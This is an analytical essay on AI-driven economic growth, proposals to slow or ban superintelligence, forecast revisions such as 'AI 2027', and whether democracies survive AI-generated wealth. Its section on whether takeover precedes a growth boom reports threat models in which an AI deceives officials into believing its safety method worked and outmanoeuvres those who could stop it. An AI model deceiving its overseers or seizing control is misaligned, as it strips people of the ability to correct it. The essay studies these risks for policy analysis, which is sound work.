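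### Laws, inspectors and treaties

None of these plans works if companies can ignore it. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, committing the companies to safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on common limits, since a company that is cautious alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines, because a single careless company could endanger everyone. The law would let American states set stricter rules, and a company that obeyed it could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

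Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that two progressive members of the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. A ban would be a simpler rule because regulators would not have to keep deciding whether a company's safeguards were good enough, but they would still have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone finished building it.

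Every version depends on inspectors who understand the technology as well as the companies do. To check a perplexity figure, they would have to read the training data and algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports Amodei's first three principles but doubts that they have "teeth". A company that wanted to satisfy only the letter of the law could write one risk assessment for the regulator and work from another. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to judge whether a company has kept to the limit.

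Aguirre's plan would require even more of governments, because they would have to control large amounts of computing power. It would also become less effective if companies learned to build more capable models with less computing power. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, so a cap at that level would have allowed most of them.

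### Rivalry between states

Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether the United States can slow down enough without China. Lifland thinks learning to align superintelligence with high confidence would take many years, far longer than America's lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

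Some ways of slowing AI development might barely reduce America's lead over China. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American work. These companies train on the answers of American models, buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others have shown to work. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for six more months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait six more months to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing or on automated research would shrink the lead somewhat, since they would slow the American companies themselves.

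ChinaTalk's estimate makes a slowdown of several months look feasible without a treaty. It doesn't make a slowdown of many years look feasible, because Chinese companies would eventually reach the frontier and could then keep advancing on their own. Permanent bans such as Casar and Sanders's would need other countries to adopt them too.

A treaty looked unlikely in the autumn of 2026. Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker measure than inspecting each other's data centres.

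### Where to draw the line

Even willing governments would have trouble deciding where to set the limit on AI. Amodei accepts that self-improvement is a spectrum. Aguirre's rule depends on autonomy, which a company can add to a general tool by letting it use a computer and run repeatedly on its own output. The resulting agent would often be more profitable, too. Sytsma cites the independent researcher Gwern, who argues that agents inherently outperform tools. Millions of permitted systems working together might also amount to a superintelligence, even if none of them crossed a limit.

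A limit on AI capability can be useful even if it doesn't match a natural boundary. Speed limits save lives even though nothing special happens at 100 kilometres an hour. But legislators chose speed limits after seeing many accidents, and nobody can learn the safe limit for superintelligence that way. Governments would have to leave a wide safety margin, which would mean giving up much of the growth if most of it comes from the last stage of automation.

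The potential for a sudden jump in capability would also grow while the limit was in place. Larsen and colleagues point out that if companies keep discovering better training methods but are not allowed to use them, anyone who breaks the limit or steals the methods can leap ahead. The same could happen when a government lifts the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on new methods, which would slow some of the useful progress that people hoped to keep.

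### Whether a growing economy could stop

*The economic alignment problem* (February 2026) argues that an economy built on growth can't halt at a safe stage. It proposes a remedy from post-growth economics, which aims to meet people's needs within environmental limits and doesn't treat rising output as the goal. In such an economy, people would favour tools over autonomous agents and cap the resources AI could use.

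RAND's figures partly support the diagnosis. In Sytsma's model, reaching Agent World one year sooner is worth about 60 percent of annual GDP, so companies and governments close to reaching it would have an enormous incentive to do so. Anthropic illustrates this pressure. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion from investors when it went public on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei published the plan for a slowdown. Those investors presumably expect the company to grow very quickly.

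Still, growing economies have sometimes given up profitable technologies. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, though, whereas superintelligence has no such substitute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also suggests that growth can make people more willing to pay for safety.

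Rivalry between states hinders the post-growth remedy too, probably more than it hinders the other plans. A country that stopped pursuing growth would fall behind its rivals in every industry, including those that supply its army. If governments could agree to give up growth, they could presumably agree to give up superintelligence, which is a smaller sacrifice.

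## Would a growth boom come before superintelligence?

People can enjoy AI-driven growth and put off superintelligence only if the growth can come first. In that case they would have warning, because nobody could overlook an economy growing by 10 percent a year. They would also have more money for safety work and some time to spend it. If superintelligence came first, they would have to face it at roughly today's level of wealth, with few signs in their daily lives that anything had changed.

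### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a widely used way to frame this question. He expects a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Output would grow about 19 percent a year during the four-year doubling and 100 percent during the one-year doubling. On this view, the world would go through a very large boom before it reached growth that probably only superintelligence could produce.

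Christiano has compared even a "slow" takeoff to the industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. An economy that grew by 5, 10, 20 and 45 percent in successive years would pass the test and could then double in the fifth year. Governments that waited for growth above 10 percent before acting would have about two years.

### Why a takeover might come before the growth

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates to about 9 percent a year or more. This doesn't quite mean that superintelligence will come before a boom, because weaker AI might be enough to leave people unable to change the outcome.

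Faster growth and a point of no return, such as an AI takeover, would both follow advances in AI after some delay. Suppose the abilities that speed up the economy arrive in 2030 and take six years to spread through it, while the abilities needed for a takeover arrive in 2033 and take one year to have their effect. The takeover would then come in 2034 and the boom in 2036, even though the economically useful abilities arrived three years before the ones needed for a takeover. Anyone who expects the boom and the takeover to happen together needs a reason to think the differences in arrival dates and delays would cancel out.

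Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect the takeover to come before a growth boom. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces before it can speed up a whole economy, but a political faction could gain a great deal from one brilliant adviser, even at a million dollars a day. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. That is too expensive for routine work such as accounting, but the AI is clever enough to outmanoeuvre the people who might have stopped it.

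Building an economy also takes longer than seizing one. Firms have to design and test products, build factories, and displace competitors whose factories are already paid for, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI whose developers' safety method had failed might take over without a conquest, just by reassuring officials that the method had worked, at a time when many respected people were already saying so.

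Even useful and affordable AI might not raise growth for some time. Rival powers could keep their best systems for themselves, as in a cold war. Yudkowsky has suggested that regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until it was powerful enough to get around the rules.

Kokotajlo also cites European colonial expansion as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. A modest lead in technology had largely decided who would control the world long before it made the world rich. Kokotajlo accepts that the comparison is loose. The conquests took two centuries, and imported diseases were a major reason they succeeded in the Americas.

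Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, he expects AI products to take far less time to develop than earlier products, so firms could use a system to speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, pointed to research suggesting the opposite. Firms had to go through costly reorganisation to use steam engines, electric motors and computers, and such technologies can lower output before they raise it.

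Kokotajlo makes a good case that economic growth is an unreliable warning sign of an AI takeover. The argument is weaker as a forecast that a takeover would come before a growth boom, because listing many ways this could happen doesn't show that any of them is likely.

### "AI 2027" and its authors' revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, by then a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how the dangerous order might unfold. AI agents take over coding and then AI research, and design increasingly intelligent successors. AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. In one possible ending, according to a Romanian summary by HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), AI exterminates humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. Building these is a boom of a kind, but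 people lose control before it gets under way.

A one-year takeoff is too short for a four-year doubling. The US government publishes its first estimate of growth about a month after each quarter ends and then revises it twice, so officials would also see only three or four quarterly figures between automated coding and superintelligence.

The authors called the scenario one possibility among several, and have since changed their forecasts repeatedly. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction.

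| Date | What the authors described or forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coding and superintelligence, both in 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coding in the early 2030s (Kokotajlo's own median: late 2029) and superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates than before |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

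*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines automated coding as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The first revision came because events had moved more slowly than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July, after more data came in. At 65 percent, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in computing power and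 research staff.

The later revisions came because AI then improved faster than the authors had expected. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research more than the scenario had implied for that date, and that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on that measure.

Forecasts that move from 2027 to the 2030s and back within two years are weak evidence for any particular date. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. But whether a boom comes first depends less on the date. Even if superintelligence didn't arrive until 2034, growth would have to reach 10 percent within the next eight years for a boom to precede it, and few economists expect that.

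### What forecasters expect growth to be

The most careful survey of such expectations is the one Karger and colleagues ran for the Chicago Fed and the Forecasting Research Institute from October 2025 to February 2026. It compared five groups: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. Participants spent about eight hours on the survey on average. They first forecast growth taking everything into account, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

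In the rapid-progress scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Research that used to take years takes months or days. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth. Karger and colleagues combine the company employees and policy researchers into one group, "AI experts".

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
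|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All the groups expect growth of about 2.5 percent in the near term, a little above official projections, and no median forecast comes near a boom. In the last column's scenario, AI has outperformed people at most work for at least fifteen years, yet the economy grows by only 3.5 to 5.3 percent a year. Economists still expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050 in that scenario, with AI causing about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs. They also expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of all wealth by then. The growth forecasts put AI close to superintelligence well before any boom, as Kokotajlo does.

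The forecasters disagreed more than the medians suggest. Some AI experts expect growth well above 10 percent if AI advances rapidly, but the researchers capped extreme answers at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts. On average, economists gave rapid progress only a 14 percent chance, and they answered before most of 2026's advances. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

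*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, projects the American economy in 2030 under different assumptions about AI. In the model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it can do, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it helps each time. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of the tasks and people use it in 60 percent of cases, so it takes part in 30 percent of the work that people did before, where it more than doubles productivity.

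| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Annual growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers imply growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

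Only the extreme scenario includes a boom by 2030, with the economy doubling about every four and a half years, slightly more slowly than in Christiano's test. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, says this scenario would probably require AI that repeatedly improves itself. Many people expect that process to produce superintelligence, and in this scenario it would probably begin before the boom.

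The model can't show what would happen next, because Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks and advanced robots, and their equations can't produce an explosion driven by automated research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030, because physical tasks continue to slow research. They regard this as a lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer told them they might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

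Moll and Imas consider economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. They too expect AI's capabilities to outpace growth. They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they expect weak links and several other obstacles to keep it from becoming an explosion in output.

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho also stake $240,000 that American output per person will not rise by 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that it will. At these odds, MacAskill's group should expect to gain only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. Output has to exceed its previous peak by 15 percent, so a rebound from a recession would not count.

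But the bet is poor evidence about whether a growth boom would come before superintelligence. Moll could win even if the economy were growing by 10 percent a year. And if a superintelligence killed everyone before growth rose, nobody could collect, so people who expect that have little reason to bet against Moll.

### Growth and capability in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). This is just above the 4.2 percent at which Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation begins. But output rose by only 1.1 percent over those three months, and the government first estimated the annual rate at 3.4 percent. Much of the revision came from new figures for software prices. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom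 fades* (2026) reports that large banks expect growth of 2.6 percent for 2026 and 1.9 to 2.5 percent for 2027.

Some of this growth comes from preparing for AI rather than using it. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI-related investment added about half a percentage point to American growth in 2025, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026). Building a data centre counts towards GDP even if the AI it runs never raises productivity.

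Productivity is therefore a better guide. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Labour's share of output in the same sector fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. The Anthropic scenarios use labour's share of the whole economy, starting from 60 percent, so the 53.0 percent figure doesn't put the United States halfway to the extreme scenario.

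Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in February that firms had got through the costly period of reorganisation and were starting to see the gains. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, and notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity is still small. They think the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI.

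The starting values in the Anthropic model support the Federal Reserve economists. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of the work people do, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. With the gains they assume for each task, this raises productivity by a total of about 0.3 percent, which would be very hard to detect in the national figures.

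AI's abilities have grown much faster than the economy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. At that rate, the tasks become eight times as long in a year. In the same year, AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the economy grew by two or three percent.

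This gap shows that capability doesn't quickly turn into output by itself, and that people who watch GDP will learn about advances in AI late. In 2020, Kokotajlo described people who reasoned that a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 implied nearly a 50 percent chance of 8 percent world growth by 2025. Growth stayed far below that, so their reasoning would have led them to think transformative AI was much less likely, just as AI was improving faster than ever. The gap is also some evidence against Christiano's reply, since developers have replaced their models many times while most firms were still barely using AI.

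This evidence leaves open whether a boom will come and whether superintelligence is close. The Anthropic scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so an economy on its way to 15 percent growth would look much the same today as one on its way to 2.4 percent. AI does well on long coding tasks and mathematical proofs, but a computer can check that work, and Kapoor and colleagues found AI much weaker at open-ended research.

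### How AI research could speed up on its own

Most of the delays that economists describe occur after an AI works, while customers are adopting it. An AI company can use a new model as soon as the company trusts it, for work that its staff already do on computers. If the model helps them build a better one, and the better one helps more, capability can rise quickly before most customers have adopted any of these models.

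Using AI to expand AI research could have an enormous effect on AI while barely changing the growth statistics. If AI research made up 0.2 percent of GDP, for example, tripling the amount of research would raise GDP by only 0.4 percent, once.

METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who report these figures, calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that speed, seven months bring about as much progress as a year used to.

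METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A year's progress would then take between about nine months, which is useful but far from an explosion, and four months. The estimate also covers only one company. Still, Lifland and colleagues had not expected such a large effect so soon, and all of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, economic growth doesn't reach 15 percent until around the start of 2030. If both were right, research would be automated two or three years before the boom.

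AI research is also limited by computing power. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and a thousand good ideas are of limited use if there is only enough computing power to test ten. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power to grow more slowly in the coming years, which would offset some of the gain from automation. Amodei has proposed a rule that would make companies wait before using a new model for research, which would slow the process a little more.

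AI companies also depend on the rest of the economy for money. Private investment in AI could exceed $2 trillion worldwide in 2026, according to outside estimates cited in the Gulf News article. Investors who expect a boom can provide such sums for years before it begins. But if revenue fell short of their expectations and they withdrew, research would slow just when it needed more chips. A long period of low growth could therefore delay superintelligence as well as the boom, and this is probably the best argument that AI capability can't advance very far ahead of the economy.

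### Observations that would decide the order

The speed of AI research is the most useful figure to watch. If it rose from two times the historical pace to five or ten times during 2027 and 2028 while the economy grew by about 2 percent, superintelligence would very likely come first. If it stayed near two times the historical pace, because chips were scarce or AI remained poor at open-ended research, the rest of the economy would have time to catch up.

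For a boom to come first, the share of work that people use AI for would soon have to rise from about 1.4 percent in 2026 to something like 30 percent, with large gains from each use. Productivity should then climb for several quarters in sectors that neither build data centres nor sell AI, such as health care and retail. Growth that came mainly from investment in AI would be weak evidence that a boom was coming first, since the same spending would also speed up AI research.

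Which comes first also depends on whether a typical firm finishes adopting one generation of AI before a much better one replaces it. Christiano's order requires adoption to take months. If adoption takes years and developers make a large advance every few months, most of the economy will always be using AI far behind the best.

The timing also depends on who can use the best systems. If companies sell each model soon after training it, at a price ordinary firms can afford, growth might keep up with capability. If they keep their strongest models for their own research, or governments reserve them for military use, capability could advance a long way before it affected economic output.

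However, warning can come without a boom. Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff less by GDP than by whether, before the point of no return, smaller failures teach people something, many different AI systems and developers are involved, and the public is worried. By 2026, people had some of the warning that a boom would have brought, but none of the extra wealth. They were worried, and the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, while the economy grew at close to its usual rate.

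None of these observations would reveal the point of no return. Figures on how fast research is moving and what unreleased models can do would come closest, but only a few companies hold them, and no statistical office collects them.

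## What each view assumes about government, and whether such government would last

All six views of growth and catastrophe rely on a government, or on the hypothetical planner that stands in for one in economic models, to restrain AI, share out its profits or at least keep order while the economy changes. The table shows what eight works expect from AI and the kind of government each one needs.

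| Work | AI considered | Growth expected | Catastrophe feared | What government must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Takes over more and more tasks | 2.5% a year by 2075, or nearly 10% by 2040 | None in the model | Enforce contracts and property rights |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Very capable, under human control | Gradual, over decades | Misuse and accidents | Keep regulators, courts and elections working |
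| Jones, *The AI Dilemma* | Any AI that speeds up growth | 10% in the main example | Extinction | Switch AI off everywhere |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Any technology | 2% in the main example | Any existential catastrophe | Enforce ever stricter safety rules for centuries |
| Carvalho | Up to human level | Possibly none | Extreme concentration of power | Restrain owners while it still can |
| Growiec and Prettner | Better than people at every task | 5–40% after AI takes over | Extinction | Refuse to build AI |
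| Aguirre | Tools only | Not quantified | Loss of control | Control computing power in every country |
| Amodei | Models that help build their successors | Much faster than now | Loss of control | Pass strict laws and make companies obey them |

### Stated and unstated assumptions

Some writers state their assumptions about government. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* assumes at the outset that society can decide about AI collectively, as a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss what happens if countries decide separately, and Amodei says the rules must be compulsory.

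Other assumptions are so ordinary that they go unstated. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms own machines and keep what the machines earn, so someone must be protecting that property from thieves, mobs and greedy officials. Without that protection, owners would invest less and growth would come later than in the simulations.

Carvalho's self-sufficient family can do without workers and customers, but it still needs protection, because its land and robots are worth stealing and the government that used to guard them has lost much of its revenue. Carvalho's conclusion about democracy holds if the family can build robot guards. Otherwise, the family has to bargain with whoever can protect it, and ordinary people might regain some influence.

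Jones's planner must be able to stop AI everywhere. If that is impossible, it may be better never to start. In a talk summarised by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), Jones said that AI differs from nuclear technology because it combines a risk of extinction with enormous potential benefits. This would make stopping politically hard, because the more people enjoyed those benefits, the more of them would oppose switching the AI off. Growiec and Prettner's planner avoids this problem by refusing AI at the outset. But if a company or a rival country builds it anyway, their calculation can only measure how bad the gamble is.

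Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion changes the most if no government ever gives up consumption for safety, because faster growth then brings catastrophe closer. In their main example, the yearly hazard is about 0.1 percent today and rises in step with technology until the planner starts doing so. If that never happens, their formula gives about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe over fifty years of 2 percent growth, and more than 70 percent over fifty years of 10 percent growth. Faster growth also brings catastrophe closer in a milder case that Growiec and Prettner consider, in which AI runs the world without reducing existential risk and the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. The hazard then rises by a fixed amount each year, about five times as much at 10 percent growth as at 2 percent.

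Kapoor and colleagues' forecast that change will be slow depends less on good government than their hope that it will be safe. Hospitals can be slow to adopt AI under any regime, but making them resilient takes money and competent officials. Aguirre's limits would fail if one country with enough chips refused to join, and the countries that had obeyed would fall behind it. If companies could fool the regulator under Amodei's law, the law would delay only the honest ones.

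A dictatorship could do some of this, since switching off AI requires power but not elections. But a dictator might accept risks that the population would refuse. Anyone who expects voters to claim a share of the boom, or to remove a government that handles AI badly, assumes that democracy will last. This is probably the most widely shared assumption, and there is some historical evidence on whether it holds.

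### Rich democracies have survived

The best evidence in its favour comes from *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997), which covers 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, with incomes in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices. Democracies with incomes below $1,000 per person had a 12.5 percent chance of falling in any given year, compared with 0.9 percent for those between $5,001 and $6,000. No democracy fell at an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, although 32 democracies spent a total of 736 years above it.

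Fast growth did not make democracies more likely to fall either. Those whose economies grew by more than 5 percent a year fell at a rate of 1.3 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent for those that grew more slowly. The rate was 5.2 percent in years after incomes had fallen. Even then, no democracy with an income above $6,055 fell, over a combined 252 years of economic crisis.

Przeworski and Limongi's explanation uses the same idea as Jones's models, that an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. Each party in a rich democracy can expect a comfortable share of the national income. Seizing all of that income would add little to the winners' welfare, and the fighting would destroy capital that takes a long time to replace.

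Democracies could have had some risk of failing even though none failed in 736 years. If each had a 0.4 percent chance of falling each year, this record would still occur about one time in twenty, and nearly a fifth of democracies would fall within fifty years. The record is even weaker evidence of safety than this calculation suggests, because the calculation treats every year as a separate test, and a country's politics usually change little from one year to the next.

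The study also can't show what a long boom would do. The highest income in its sample was $18,095, in the United States in 1989. A democracy that started above $6,055 and grew by 10 percent a year would exceed that income within twelve years, so the sample can't include one that grew that fast for that long.

It is also uncertain whether wealth protected these countries. *Democracy, Development and the International System* argues that economic development stabilises democracies, but notes that some researchers trace both wealth and democracy to the same events in early modern Europe. If they are right, making a democracy richer may not make it more stable.

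Wealth may protect dictatorships as well. Above $7,000, Przeworski and Limongi count thirty years of dictatorship and only one change to democracy. The sample is small, but it suggests that if a rich democracy fell during an AI boom, further growth might help keep the new rulers in power.

### Wealth that needs few workers

Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) argues that there was no sound reason to exclude them. These countries may be the most informative cases for AI, because oil brings in a lot of money while employing few people, and Amadori and colleagues point out that AI could make every industry work that way.

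Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on exports of oil or other minerals were less democratic. This held after adjusting for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's democracy score five years earlier. Ross proposes that a government with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support, and pay for more police and soldiers. Growth from oil also doesn't require the educated, specialised workforce whose bargaining power may help bring about democracy elsewhere.

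Countries with and without oil differ in other ways, such as their colonial history, so oil might not be the cause. When Ross compared each country only with itself at other times, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) also looked at changes within countries, and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy. The published version (2011) criticises earlier studies for covering short periods, and uses data going back to 1800.

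In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed those data and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on it. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. This later effect remained when they compared each country with itself over time.

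Who receives an industry's profits therefore seems to matter a great deal, perhaps more than how few workers it needs. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reports that oil is the only resource researchers have consistently linked to less democracy, although mines employ few people too. The profits from AI now go to companies, as most oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that nationalised AI would look more like an oil state after 1980. Ross cites a study of five former Soviet republics in which oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. This is awkward for proposals that governments own AI on the public's behalf. Giving shares directly to citizens might avoid the problem.

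Most of this research examines whether dictatorships become democratic, while the main question about AI is whether existing democracies would survive. The studies in Ross's review disagree about survival. Some find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms those that are poorer or have weaker institutions.

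Local studies are less comforting, because they find that elected officials who receive windfalls tend to stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10 percent rise in federal transfers to a town was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found. In an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, those in a group that simulated taxation monitored their officials more closely, while those in a group that simulated a windfall did not.

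### Why the two kinds of evidence diverge

As most rich countries grew rich, employers came to need skilled workers, who could strike or leave, and governments came to depend on those workers' taxes. Przeworski and Limongi's figures for income per person therefore partly reflect these changes too. Oil raises income without these changes, and AI might do the same in countries that already have strong democratic institutions. Few countries had such institutions before their income rose this way. Norway did, and it has remained a democracy, but it still needs most of its people to work.

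Przeworski and Limongi did test one of the other possible causes, workforce education. They found that income had a much stronger effect, which is some evidence that wealth itself helps.

But their explanation for this would be weaker in an AI boom. It requires every party to expect a decent share of national income under democracy. People who had lost their wages and feared that the next government would cut their benefits might feel they had little to lose from a fight, and so might owners who feared that voters would take their machines. The explanation also requires capital to be slow to replace. If machines can build more machines, an economy growing by 10 percent a year could lose half its output and recover in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent growth.

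### How much governments depend on taxing work

Rich democracies still raise money very differently from oil states. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67 percent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent of British revenue. If these figures include all personal income tax, they overstate the dependence on wages, since people also pay income tax on dividends and other investment returns.

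If wages disappeared and revenue from taxes on everything else grew in line with the economy, then on Dorrell's figures the American economy would have to triple before the government collected as much as it does now. The British economy would have to grow by 85 percent.

| Annual growth | Years to replace American employment taxes | Years to replace British employment taxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56 | 31 |
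| 5% | 23 | 13 |
| 10% | 12 | 6.5 |

A real boom would therefore solve much of the revenue problem, but governments would have to borrow or raise other taxes in the meantime, and they would have many more people to support. The worst case for the public finances is AI that replaces a lot of workers without making the economy grow much faster.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) accepts that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so tax revenue would shrink as a share of a growing economy just as the cost of income support rose. It proposes starting investment accounts for all Americans now, because the accounts need years to grow. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, the government might also need new taxes, for example on consumption, capital gains or the use of AI. These policies would work only if the government could still collect taxes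 from the richest companies and still wanted to share the money.

Taxes on capital could be expensive to collect because owners can move capital abroad. Dorrell cites researchers at the International Monetary Fund who modelled a 15 percent tax on capital income in Britain and found that households would lose more than twice as much income as the tax raised. But a higher tax on capital would give firms less reason to replace people. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that American taxes add about 25 percent to the cost of labour and only 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment.

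It is less clear that a government would become less democratic just because it stopped taxing wages. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes provoked revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

### What the 1930s can show

Mass unemployment helped destroy German democracy. According to Dorrell, German unemployment was just over 30 percent when Hitler took power in 1933. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe for 2030, American unemployment reaches only 11.9 percent, though it could keep rising.

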